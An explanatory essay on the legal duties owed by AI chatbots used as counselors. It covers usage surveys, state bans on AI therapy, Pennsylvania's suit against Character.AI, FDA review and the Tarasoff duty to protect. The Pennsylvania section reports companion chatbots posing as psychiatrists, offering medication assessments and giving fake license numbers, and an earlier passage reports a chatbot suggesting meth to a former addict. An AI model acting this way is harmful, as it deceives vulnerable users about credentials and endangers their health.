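# Legal duties for AI systems used as counselors

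## People who use chatbots as counselors, and where legal duties come from

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which companies train on large amounts of text and then tune to give replies that people find useful. Most users want information or help with work, but a sizeable minority also write about grief, panic or a failing marriage and ask what to do. A system used this way is a de facto counselor, whatever its maker says it is for. It has no license, and companies usually don't sell it as a source of psychological help. Lawmakers, judges and scholars disagree about what these companies owe to users who confide in their systems and to anyone those users might hurt.

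### How many people confide in chatbots

Roughly 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support, and among those under 30 the share is one in five. These are the best recent figures, and they come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 49% of adults use chatbots at all.

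Other surveys have found much higher rates. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had done so. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists American surveys that found rates of 24% and 35% in samples of roughly 1,800 adults, and 49% among 499 adults with a past or present mental health condition.

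The estimates differ partly because Pew's 10% is a share of all adults; among those who use chatbots, the share is about 20%. Differences in definitions and recruitment also explain some of the gap, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, and the 499 adults came from a non-random online sample. Pew's figure is probably the safest for the whole population. The higher figures give a rougher idea of what people do when they are already unwell.

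In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, surveyed 2,028 people. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, which included companionship and social interaction as well as support. Only 8% did so weekly, and 4% daily. This matters for the law because several of the proposed duties assume a continuing relationship, which most of these users do not have.

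Two good surveys of teenagers give different figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), also from Pew, found that 12% of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 had gotten emotional support or advice from a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, surveyed in November 2025, had used a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The second figure is higher because the question was broader and the sample included young adults, whose use was highest (24.1% at ages 18 to 21).

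The same team had found 13.1% in an earlier survey, conducted in February and March 2025 (*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). The rise therefore took well under a year, though a change in wording may explain some of it. McBain and colleagues found that 42.8% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for such advice did so at least monthly and that 63.3% had told no one. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely to use a chatbot this way, but most of the users had not recently talked to a physician about it.

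Company records count conversations, not people. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as "affective" in a 2025 study cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The category covered interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a sample of one million conversations and found that about 6% were requests for guidance on what to do in one's own life. These included questions about careers and money, so the figure is not a measure of counseling. Even a small share of users can be a large number of people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users across its products, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If one in a hundred of them confided in ChatGPT, that would be twelve million people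 a week. OpenAI has also published estimates of how many users are in crisis.

### Three kinds of system

General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini, answer questions and do tasks of almost any kind. Companion chatbots keep up a personal relationship with the user, often while playing a character. The best known is Replika, whose maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025. Companies also sell apps for mental health, such as Woebot, Earkick and Ash.

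The categories of chatbot overlap. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) distinguishes companions from assistants by the companion's relational purpose and the settings that serve it, since both increasingly run on the same software and people use both for advice and comfort. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* groups Replika with Woebot as a product marketed for mental health support. A product's label can also change. Newsday reported in September 2025 that Earkick's website had changed its description of its cartoon panda from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care" within a week. The company had at first avoided the word "therapist", but adopted it when users began using it in their reviews.

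A single conversation may involve more than one company. The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to users in a product. OpenAI is both when someone uses ChatGPT. A start-up that rents a model from a large laboratory and sells it as a wellness app is only the deployer, and it may know a lot about its users but little about why the model behaves as it does. A duty to change the training therefore has to fall on the developer, while either company can be required to put a hotline number on the screen.

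Of the three kinds, the general-purpose assistant is the hardest to write law for. It also accounted for nearly six in ten emotional uses in the AISI survey, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy*. A legislature can define a mental health app by what its seller claims, and a companion by what its designers built it to do. Neither test covers an assistant, because the user starts the counseling. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) says that nobody originally built these models for emotional support, and that people adapt them to it.

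Some people start using a chatbot for other purposes and come to use it as a counselor. *Digital Companionship* (2025) interviewed 15 users of ChatGPT and 15 of Replika. Thirteen of the ChatGPT users thought of it as a productivity tool or personal assistant, but some came to use it for emotional support too. One man went to ChatGPT with questions about his son's medical problems and ended up confiding in it about them. Another participant said it helped with emotional issues "like a counselor". The paper calls this fluid use. When use changes this way, there is no obvious point at which a counseling rule would begin to apply.

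Lawmakers therefore have to choose whether legal duties should depend on how a chatbot is marketed or how people use it. A law limited to chatbots marketed for counseling misses most of the counseling people seek from chatbots, and Newsday noted that many of the state laws passed in 2025 do not cover generic chatbots such as ChatGPT. Basing the duties on use would cover any program to which a person might express sadness, even one opened for help with a spreadsheet.

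People use chatbots for emotional support despite disclaimers. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 study that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection", but also described how people use it for that. In its 2026 study, Anthropic reported that some users said they had come to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, a survey that followed the removal of one mental health app, found similar reasons among 157 people who named general-purpose AI as a source of support. Of these, 78.3% gave instant access as a reason and 73.9% gave cost. Nearly a third of those who answered a further question called it their main source of support. These people had been looking for this kind of help, so the proportions would not hold for chatbot users at large.

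### Where a legal duty comes from

American courts treat most claims of careless injury as negligence claims. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is the defendant's legal obligation to take reasonable care toward the plaintiff, and breach is a failure to take that care. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that it followed closely enough for it to be fair to hold the defendant responsible. Damage means an actual injury, and courts compensate for death or bodily harm much more readily than for distress alone. A judge first decides whether the defendant had a duty. If there was none, the case usually ends before a jury hears how the defendant behaved.

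For most conduct the duty is easy to establish, because anyone whose actions create a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people at risk. But American law imposes no general duty to rescue, even when rescue would be simple and safe. In *Osterlind v. Hill* (1928), a man had rented a canoe to a drunk customer. The canoe overturned, and the customer clung to it for about half an hour, shouting for help, before he drowned. According to the complaint, the owner heard him and did nothing. The highest court of Massachusetts held that the owner was not liable. A modern court might well decide the case differently, but the basic rule survives. Not every jurisdiction follows it. France and Germany make it a crime in some circumstances to withhold help from a person in danger, and Vermont and Minnesota have mild versions of such a law.

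The main exception is for special relationships. Innkeepers must take reasonable steps to protect their guests, as schools must for their pupils. Some relationships also oblige one party to protect outsiders from the other. California's supreme court found in *Tarasoff* in 1976 that therapists can have this duty. Another exception covers people who start to help when they did not have to. They must then use reasonable care, at least if failing to do so would leave the person worse off.

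Chatbots fit badly into this scheme, which depends on telling an act from an omission. Unlike a bystander, who can stay silent, a chatbot answers every message. If an answer encourages a suicidal person, his family can argue that the company acted and that the ordinary duty applies. If the answers were kind and harmless, and the family complains that nobody called for help, they are alleging an omission and need a special relationship or one of the other exceptions.

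Legal duties also come from sources other than negligence. Some licensing statutes allow only license holders to practice an activity such as psychotherapy (a practice restriction), while others restrict only who may use the professional title (a title restriction). Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, in many states even without proof of carelessness. Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, so a false claim can bring a penalty even if the product has injured nobody. Fiduciary law imposes a duty of loyalty, which requires trustees, lawyers and some others in positions of trust to put the interests of the people they serve before their own.

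### An invented case: Dale and the assistant

Dale, 41, has just been fired from his warehouse job, and he opens a general-purpose assistant to rewrite his résumé. In the first week he writes about little else. In the second he mentions that he is not sleeping, and that his supervisor, Curtis Boyd, lied to get rid of him. The assistant replies sympathetically and drafts a complaint to the company. One night in the third week Dale writes that his daughters would be better off with the insurance money. The reply includes a crisis line. Dale answers that he is fine and goes back to the complaint. In the fourth week he writes that he knows which bar Boyd goes to on Fridays, and that somebody ought to make him feel what this is like. He does not ask about weapons or describe a plan, and he has told nobody else what he has written to the assistant.

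Most of the text is about a résumé, but two people may be in danger. No single message is enough to tell whether either of them is.

A licensed therapist who had heard all this would owe Dale confidentiality and the care of a competent professional. She would ask him directly about suicide, find out whether he had the means at hand, and work out with him what to do on the bad nights. Her duty to Boyd would depend on the state and on whether the remark about the bar amounted to a serious threat, which two good therapists could disagree about. Ryan Calo, a law professor and co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, says bluntly that a therapist who knows that someone will get hurt has "an obligation to warn them". In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), he wonders whether the same obligation would be appropriate for AI to the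 extent that "someone is substituting chat for a therapist". Dale is a difficult case for that test because he wanted help with a résumé and never chose the chatbot as a substitute for a therapist.

If Dale had hired a life coach, she would generally not have needed a license. She would have owed him what their contract promised and reasonable care in her coaching. In a state that restricts who may practice therapy, she would also have had to stop short of providing it. No settled rule would have required her to protect Boyd.

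In nearly every state, a friend would have no legal duty to act, whatever he owed Dale as a friend. If he went to bed that night instead of driving over, neither Dale's family nor Boyd would normally have a claim against him, unless he had encouraged Dale or lent him a gun.

The maker of a product owes its duties earlier, and to more people. It has to design for the uses it can reasonably foresee, including ones it never advertised, and to warn of dangers that users would not see for themselves. The surveys found that one American adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, and AI companies publish studies of the habit, so a developer can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen Dale's use. Boyd would have a weaker claim. Makers can be liable to bystanders, but if Dale attacked him, the company would argue that Dale's own crime caused the harm.

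But nobody expects a ladder maker to hold the ladder for the buyer, and after the sale the maker doesn't know who is climbing it. The company that runs Dale's assistant is still involved in the fourth week, because its servers process each message as he sends it and may store the earlier ones. One could treat the company more like the therapist for that reason, or argue that it is still like the ladder maker but has better records of how its product is used.

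## The view that only licensed or approved providers may offer therapy

Every American state licenses psychologists and clinical social workers. The most direct way to regulate AI systems that act as counselors is to apply the same rule to them, so that nobody may offer therapy to the public unless a licensed person conducts it. Illinois did this in August 2025, two months after Nevada passed a similar law. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven such states as of November 2026. That count is generous, because the laws of Colorado and Tennessee mainly restrict what companies may claim. Another version of the view would let a machine give therapy once a regulator has tested and approved it.

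### The case for a license

People have trouble telling a good therapist from a bad one, and they are worst at it when they most need help. A homeowner can judge a roofer's work the next time it rains, but a depressed man who feels no better after ten sessions can't tell whether the therapist was incompetent, the method was wrong for him, or he would have been worse off without it. Feeling better isn't a reliable sign of good therapy either. A client would probably enjoy talking to someone who agreed with everything he said, but a competent therapist wouldn't do that. Under licensing, a board assesses the therapist's competence beforehand, so the judgment doesn't rest only on someone in distress.

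To get a license, a therapist normally has to earn a graduate degree, pass an exam and practice under supervision for a long period. A licensing board can then suspend her even if no client has proved an injury in court. Courts also settled long ago that therapists owe their clients a duty of care, so a client who sues for negligence does not have to argue that this first element exists.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation licenses the state's therapists. Its head, Mario Treto Jr., said in the department's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals" and that the law leaves this care to "trained experts who prioritize patient care above all else". Kyle Hillman, of the state's social workers' association, called the law "a win for both public protection and professional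 integrity". Nevada's social workers made the same case in NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*, complaining of platforms that claimed to offer therapy "without credentials, oversight, or accountability". In Maine, an opinion piece in the Sun Journal noted that the state already has a department to keep unqualified people out of certain trades and professions, and supported doing the same for AI therapy.

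These associations have an interest in the outcome. IDFPR's own announcement lists protecting the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers as one of the law's benefits. Its evidence of harm was also rather thin, consisting of expert testimony at a legislative hearing and a news report that a therapy chatbot had recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. This is a reason to check whether each part of these laws protects clients or only the profession, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

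The law could provide some of the benefits of licensing without barring AI systems from offering therapy. Someone harmed by ChatGPT can sue OpenAI, which can pay a far larger judgment than any therapist, but the law has not settled what duty the company owes him. A legislature could create that duty without requiring a license. Training and supervision are harder to replace, since licensing boards have exams for people and it is not obvious what the equivalent for a model would be. Discipline is even harder to replace, because a therapist who loses her license can no longer make a living in her profession, while a large company can treat an occasional fine as a cost of business.

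### The Illinois act, clause by clause

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The word "improve" makes the definition so broad that, taken literally, it could cover a yoga class.

Under Section 20, no individual, corporation or entity may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Because "provide" and "advertise" are separate verbs, a company that provided unlicensed therapy without advertising it would still break the law. The list of licensed professionals runs from clinical psychologists to music therapists, but it leaves out physicians, even though psychiatrists are physicians.

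The same section bars license holders from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, or produce treatment plans without their review and approval. They also may not let it "detect emotions or mental states". *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, a blog post by a researcher who writes as levon003, interprets this as ruling out any tool that infers a patient's state of mind from a session transcript, and perhaps even some moderation filters in online communities that therapists run. On that reading, a therapist could not have software search her transcripts for signs of suicide risk that she had missed. The case for licensing gives this rule little support, because a qualified person would still make the decisions.

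A license holder may use AI for "administrative support", such as scheduling, reminders and billing. She may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes keeping therapy notes, analyzing anonymized data and finding referrals. She stays fully responsible for whatever the AI produces. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, she must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's written consent. Clicking "accept" on general terms of use does not count as consent.

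The act exempts religious counseling, peer support and some self-help material. The first two exemptions follow older rules about unlicensed human helpers and seem to cover only people. Peer support has to come from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or addiction, and religious counseling from clergy or other religious leaders. Although levon003 concludes that spiritual support chatbots remain legal, these definitions suggest otherwise, unless a pastor could count as providing the counseling through the chatbot.

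Companies will get more use out of the self-help exemption, which covers publicly available materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services". levon003 admits having no idea where therapy ends and self-help begins, and suspects that companies could turn some therapy products into interactive self-help tools.

IDFPR can investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, which might be a product, a user or a conversation. For a service with a hundred thousand users in the state, the maximum penalty could be $10,000 if the product is one violation, or $1 billion if each user is. The act has no provision that lets an injured user sue.

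### Whether the act reaches a general assistant

Suppose Dale lives in Illinois and uses an assistant whose company has never called it a therapist. The text of the act gives some support to both sides.

On the broad reading, the company is providing therapy. The definition does not require anyone to call the service therapy, and the replies to Dale's sleeplessness and despair were meant to make him feel better. The act's examples of "therapeutic communication" include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress", which the assistant did in the second week.

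But those examples matter less than they seem to. The act uses the term "therapeutic communication" only in its rules for license holders, and limits it to "a clinical or professional setting". The ban on companies depends on the definition of therapy services, and a service "provided to" improve someone's mental health most naturally means one that a company supplies for that purpose. Dale's company supplied its tool for answering questions and drafting documents. Representative Bob Morgan, who supported the bill, also said that people in Illinois would keep "many helpful, therapeutic relaxation and calming apps", so he at least did not think the act banned every app that calms people.

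The narrow reading is probably right. It would be harder to defend if the company advertised its assistant as someone to talk to at night, or published figures on how well it comforts people.

### Nevada, Maine and Vermont

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) deals with general assistants more directly. It forbids companies to make available an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person did it. On an ordinary reading, that description doesn't fit an assistant built for nearly every task. But developers do train assistants to handle conversations about suicide, and the better they do it, the closer the assistant comes to fitting the description. The law shouldn't give a company a reason to leave its model bad at responding to suicidal users. A court could avoid this result by treating crisis handling as a safety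 feature rather than care.

Under the Nevada law, a company also may not state or imply that its system can provide professional mental health care or that it is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor, and may not "knowingly cause or program" the system to do so. The word "knowingly" could matter a lot for companion chatbots, whose characters can claim credentials that nobody at the company wrote. Self-help products remain lawful if they don't purport to offer professional care. Licensed providers have less freedom than in Illinois. They may use AI only for administrative tasks and must check for themselves anything it compiles from a session. Public schools may not use AI to do a counselor's mental health work.

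Maine's law, LD 2082, closely follows Illinois's. According to MHA's *Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), from the state's hospital association, it also bans providing, advertising or offering therapy without a licensed professional. The law firm Orrick says it makes exceptions for AI used solely in approved research and for AI interventions that federal health officials have authorized. Illinois has neither exception. Another apparent difference is that Orrick's summary of what Maine therapists may not let AI do omits detecting emotions. The bill's supporters seem to have expected it to affect general assistants. In Maine House Democrats' *Kuhn presents measure to clarify how AI can be used*, they said it would ensure that chatbots "such as ChatGPT" could not replace live therapists. But a press release is weak evidence of what a statute means, and Maine's ban raises the same question as Illinois's.

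Vermont's lawmakers wanted "to prohibit independent AI therapy bots", one of them explained in VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care?* (2026). The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) bars companies from offering mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them or they are part of an approved study. It defines those services as working "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". A therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. Because of the "and", a company whose chatbot comforted someone through months of panic attacks but never diagnosed anything or chose a treatment could argue that it had not provided a mental health service.

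The Vermont act also defines professionals more broadly than the others do. It includes peer support providers and psychotherapists without a license, so in effect it requires only a human who does this work. But its enforcement is tougher, because a violation counts as a breach of the state's consumer protection law, under which both the attorney general and private parties can sue.

Rhode Island will have a ban like the one in Illinois from January 1, 2027, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). California's legislature passed a similar ban, SB 903, but the governor vetoed it in September 2026. The final votes were 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists associations of psychologists, family therapists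 and behavioral health providers as the bill's sponsors.

### Colorado and Tennessee

News reports usually list Colorado among the states with bans. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* has two separate parts. The first prohibits therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with a client unless therapist, client and AI are all taking part in real time, and requires therapists to review and approve any treatment plan the AI generates.

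The second part applies to everyone, including AI companies, and restricts only claims. Nobody may use words in an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs that represent it as providing psychotherapy, or that imply its output comes from a licensed therapist or is equivalent to a therapist's services. This part also bars anyone from suggesting that a user's data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality. That rule is sensible, because people who believe their data is protected in this way may reveal more than they otherwise would.

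In DHInsights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026), Gretchen Rydin, one of the law's sponsors, says it prohibits "the use of AI to independently provide therapy to a patient". That prohibition applies only to licensed therapists. The new act doesn't stop an unlicensed company from offering a chatbot that talks with people about their depression, if the company follows the rules on claims. A therapist who recommends a similar chatbot to her clients needs an exemption, which covers coaching, journaling, mood monitoring and other wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders and that conspicuously disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.

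Tennessee's SB 1580 restricts only how AI systems are presented. Developers and deployers may not advertise or represent to the public that an AI system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). People can sue over violations. Nebraska took a similar approach in April 2026, barring conversational AI services from representing themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*.

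| State | What companies may not do | Enforcement against companies | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Offer AI "specifically programmed" for professional care, or claim that AI can provide it | Up to $15,000 per violation | July 1, 2025 |
| Illinois | Provide, advertise or offer therapy without a license holder | Up to $10,000 per violation | August 1, 2025 |
| Vermont | Provide, advertise or offer mental health services without a professional | Consumer protection law, including private suits | June 17, 2026 |
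| Tennessee | Claim that AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | Includes private suits | July 1, 2026 |
| Maine | Provide, advertise or offer therapy without a license holder | Unfair trade practices law | July 29, 2026 |
| Colorado | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy, equals a licensed therapist or is as confidential as one | Consumer protection law | August 12, 2026 |

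### Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies

Pennsylvania used a much older law when its Department of State and Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies on May 1, 2026. The company runs Character.AI, where users create characters and talk to them. The service has more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*.

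The case began when an investigator from the state's licensing agency opened an account and searched for "psychiatry". According to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*, the search returned many characters, including Emilie, who was described as a "doctor of psychiatry". The investigator posed as a patient, and *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that the chatbot offered to assess whether medication might help. It also claimed to be licensed in both Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), and gave a fictitious Pennsylvania license number.

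The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on the state's Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful to "practice, or attempt to offer to practice, medicine and surgery" without a license. The act lets a court order the practice to stop, and the state does not have to show that anyone was injured. This is a big advantage over a negligence claim, although the order does not compensate anyone who was injured.

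Two issues look difficult for the state. Users can create characters on the platform, so the court may have to decide whether the company is practicing medicine when a user's character claims to be a doctor. The company could also argue that the characters are fiction and that an actor who plays a psychiatrist isn't practicing medicine, although actors don't usually offer to assess audience members for medication.

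Character Technologies did not respond to WHYY's inquiry when the state announced the suit. The case then slowed, and by late July, Lopopolo reported, the company had until September 1, 2026 to file its response to the suit.

The problem extends beyond Character.AI. After the state sued, a reporter for the newsroom Spotlight PA tried the same thing on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how the reporter picked a ready-made doctor character or wrote a description to generate one, listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on all five sites gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted. The prompting matters because a user who asks a character to play a doctor and then asks for its license number is partly creating the fiction himself. Still, it is hard to see why a company would want its product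 to answer with a number.

Texas has also relied on existing law. In August 2025 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, another service for building characters, under consumer protection law over allegations that they marketed themselves as mental health tools. Lopopolo concludes that existing statutes may be the fastest way to hold these companies accountable, and that nearly every other state could copy Pennsylvania. This is plausible where a chatbot claims false credentials, but less so for Dale's assistant, which never claimed any.

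### Approving the machine

Some people who think only approved providers should offer therapy would allow an AI system to be approved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The maker of a new kind of device generally has to show, usually with clinical data, that its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular group of patients. A later product can qualify more easily if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

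Several mental health apps have completed this process. The FDA cleared Rejoyn in 2024. It is a prescription program of exercises and short lessons that adults with major depression use alongside their antidepressants. Its designers wrote the lessons in advance, so a reviewer could read them all. With a chatbot that composes each reply as it goes, a reviewer has to rely on tests of how it behaves.

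The FDA brought this problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on November 6, 2025. At that point, the agency had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and then how the risks would change if it were available without a prescription or treated children. The committee's advice does not bind the agency.

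Updates are another difficulty because, unlike a therapist's skills, a chatbot's behavior can change overnight when its developer replaces the underlying model. The FDA lets makers of AI devices file a plan for changes they expect to make. This works best for a company that controls its own model. A deployer that rents a model may have a cleared product whose behavior depends on decisions by a developer that never applied for clearance.

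State bans do not always exempt products that the FDA has cleared. Vermont lets a mental health professional prescribe or recommend an FDA-cleared product. Colorado exempts some products that the FDA has cleared for behavioral health, but only if they do not "diagnose or treat mental health disorders". That condition seems to exclude the products with the strongest evidence, such as Rejoyn, which treats depression. Illinois has no exception for cleared devices, so a company with federal clearance for a therapy chatbot would still need a license holder to conduct the therapy there, unless it persuaded a court that federal device law overrides the state's ban.

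Utah has tried something between licensing and device review. The state can relax its ordinary rules for a company that agrees to a supervised trial. Under one such agreement, announced in January 2026, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions for common drugs, and physicians review the early renewals in each class of drug before the system works on its own. Trainee therapists earn their independence in much the same way. But a doctor can check a renewal against a patient's record in a few minutes, while it is much harder to check whether a month of conversation about a marriage did any good. For therapy chatbots, Utah chose disclosure rules instead. The law containing them (HB 452) also gives a company a defense against charges of unlicensed practice if it files a detailed safety policy.

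### Whether the rule governs only labels

The biggest weakness of all these laws is that they depend heavily on how a company describes its product, while most people who confide in chatbots use general assistants. Szoke, Pridgen and Held, mental health researchers at Rush University in Chicago, note in their article on the Illinois act that such use has had only limited clinical validation. If the narrow reading of the act is right, most of these conversations would continue even if IDFPR enforced the act perfectly.

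FDA review has the same weakness, because it depends on what the maker intends the product to do. The agency also does not review low-risk products marketed for relaxation or stress relief without mention of a disease. A company can usually avoid review by not making medical claims, and it can change a label as easily as Earkick did.

Supporters can reply that labels affect what people do. Someone who believes a psychiatrist has assessed him may stop taking his pills as a result, while someone who knows he is talking to a general-purpose program is more likely to get a second opinion. False labels are also easy to police. Pennsylvania's investigator needed only an account and a search box, whereas proving that a particular conversation amounted to therapy would take expert witnesses.

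This is a good argument for a title restriction like Tennessee's, but a much weaker one for a ban on the practice. To justify a ban, supporters must argue that therapy from a machine is dangerous even when the user knows exactly what he is using. If that is true, the same words are no less dangerous coming from a general assistant. Yet the ban mainly affects companies that set out to provide therapy, including any that first tested their products in clinical trials. In Illinois, a company with good evidence that its chatbot relieves depression may not offer it as a treatment, while a competitor with no evidence can try to use the self-help exemption.

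A legislature could try to close the gap by regulating use, though free-speech law limits how far a state can license conversation. It would also have to decide when talk becomes therapy. If therapy begins when a distressed person receives sympathy, Dale's assistant would have to stop offering sympathy around the time he mentions the insurance money, when he has told nobody else. If therapy begins with a diagnosis or a treatment plan, the law would cover almost nothing the assistant wrote to him.

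## The therapist's duty to protect others, from Tarasoff to today

A license determines who may treat Dale, but it protects Curtis Boyd, the supervisor he is angry with, only if the license holder must also act on the danger to Boyd. Since the 1970s, most American states have imposed some duty of this kind on therapists. The idea came from a California lawsuit over a murder.

### The killing of Tatiana Tarasoff

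Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, was a voluntary outpatient at the university's hospital. In August 1969 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could readily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should be held in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers picked Poddar up, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then asked the police to return the letter and ordered the staff to destroy Moore's notes and take no steps to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on October 27, shortly after her return,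 he killed her.

These are her parents' allegations, as the Supreme Court of California recounted them in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The trial court had dismissed the suit before hearing any evidence, so the justices had to assume the allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a claim.

In December 1974, the court ruled that therapists had a duty to warn the potential victim. Therapists objected to having to break confidences, and police forces worried about liability for people they released. *No Duty to Warn in California* (Weinstock, Bonnici and colleagues, 2014) attributes the court's decision to rehear the case to these complaints. In its second ruling, in July 1976, the court dropped the claim against the police and replaced the duty to warn with a duty to protect. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession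 should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

The change from a duty to warn to a duty to protect matters because a therapist with a duty to warn has to give the warning even if she expects it to make things worse, while one with a duty to protect can take another reasonable step instead.

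In deciding whether a duty existed, the justices gave the most weight to whether the harm was foreseeable. But because the parents were suing over a failure to act, the common law also required the therapists to have a special relationship with either Poddar or Tatiana. They had none with Tatiana, but they did have one with Poddar, and the court held that this was enough. It noted that other courts had already held doctors liable for carelessly letting a patient infect people the doctors had never treated. The justices expressly left open whether foreseeability alone could create such a duty.

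The police also knew about the threat and briefly held Poddar in custody. The court found that they had no duty to warn because they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff. Knowing about the danger and having a good chance to stop it were not enough to create that duty.

### What the dissenters feared

The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists can't reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that it required only ordinary professional skill, and that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save.

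Justice Mosk accepted the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would have dropped the words "should determine" because he doubted that any professional standards for predicting violence existed.

Justice Clark, dissenting, thought the ruling would cause more violence than it prevented. He argued that without confidentiality, some people would never seek help, those who did would hold back, and patients would stop trusting therapists who had reported them. Far more patients make threats than carry them out, so therapists who feared lawsuits would warn about or commit many harmless people. He cited a group of 989 patients whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. In the year after a court decision forced their transfer to such hospitals, only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to warrant their return.

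The majority called forecasts like Clark's speculative. It noted that an earlier decision allowing courts to compel some disclosures did not seem to have hurt psychotherapy in California. Neither side had much evidence about what the new duty would do.

### Narrower and wider versions

Four years later, the Supreme Court of California heard another case, *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), in which nobody could have named the victim beforehand. Alameda County had custody of a juvenile offender, James F., who had said that if released he would kill a young child in the neighborhood. The county sent him home to his mother without telling her about the threat, and he killed a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority found no duty to warn. According to LexPlug's *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the duty arises only when someone has threatened "a specific or readily identifiable victim".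 Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He had a good point that the mother was easy to find and could have watched her son more closely.

California's legislature narrowed the duty further in 1985. Section 43.92 of the Civil Code protects a psychotherapist from liability for failing to predict a patient's violence, or to protect someone from it, unless the patient has communicated to her "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim" (current text, FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). This largely met Mosk's objection, because therapists were no longer liable for failing to notice a danger. Even after such a threat, a therapist is immune if she makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

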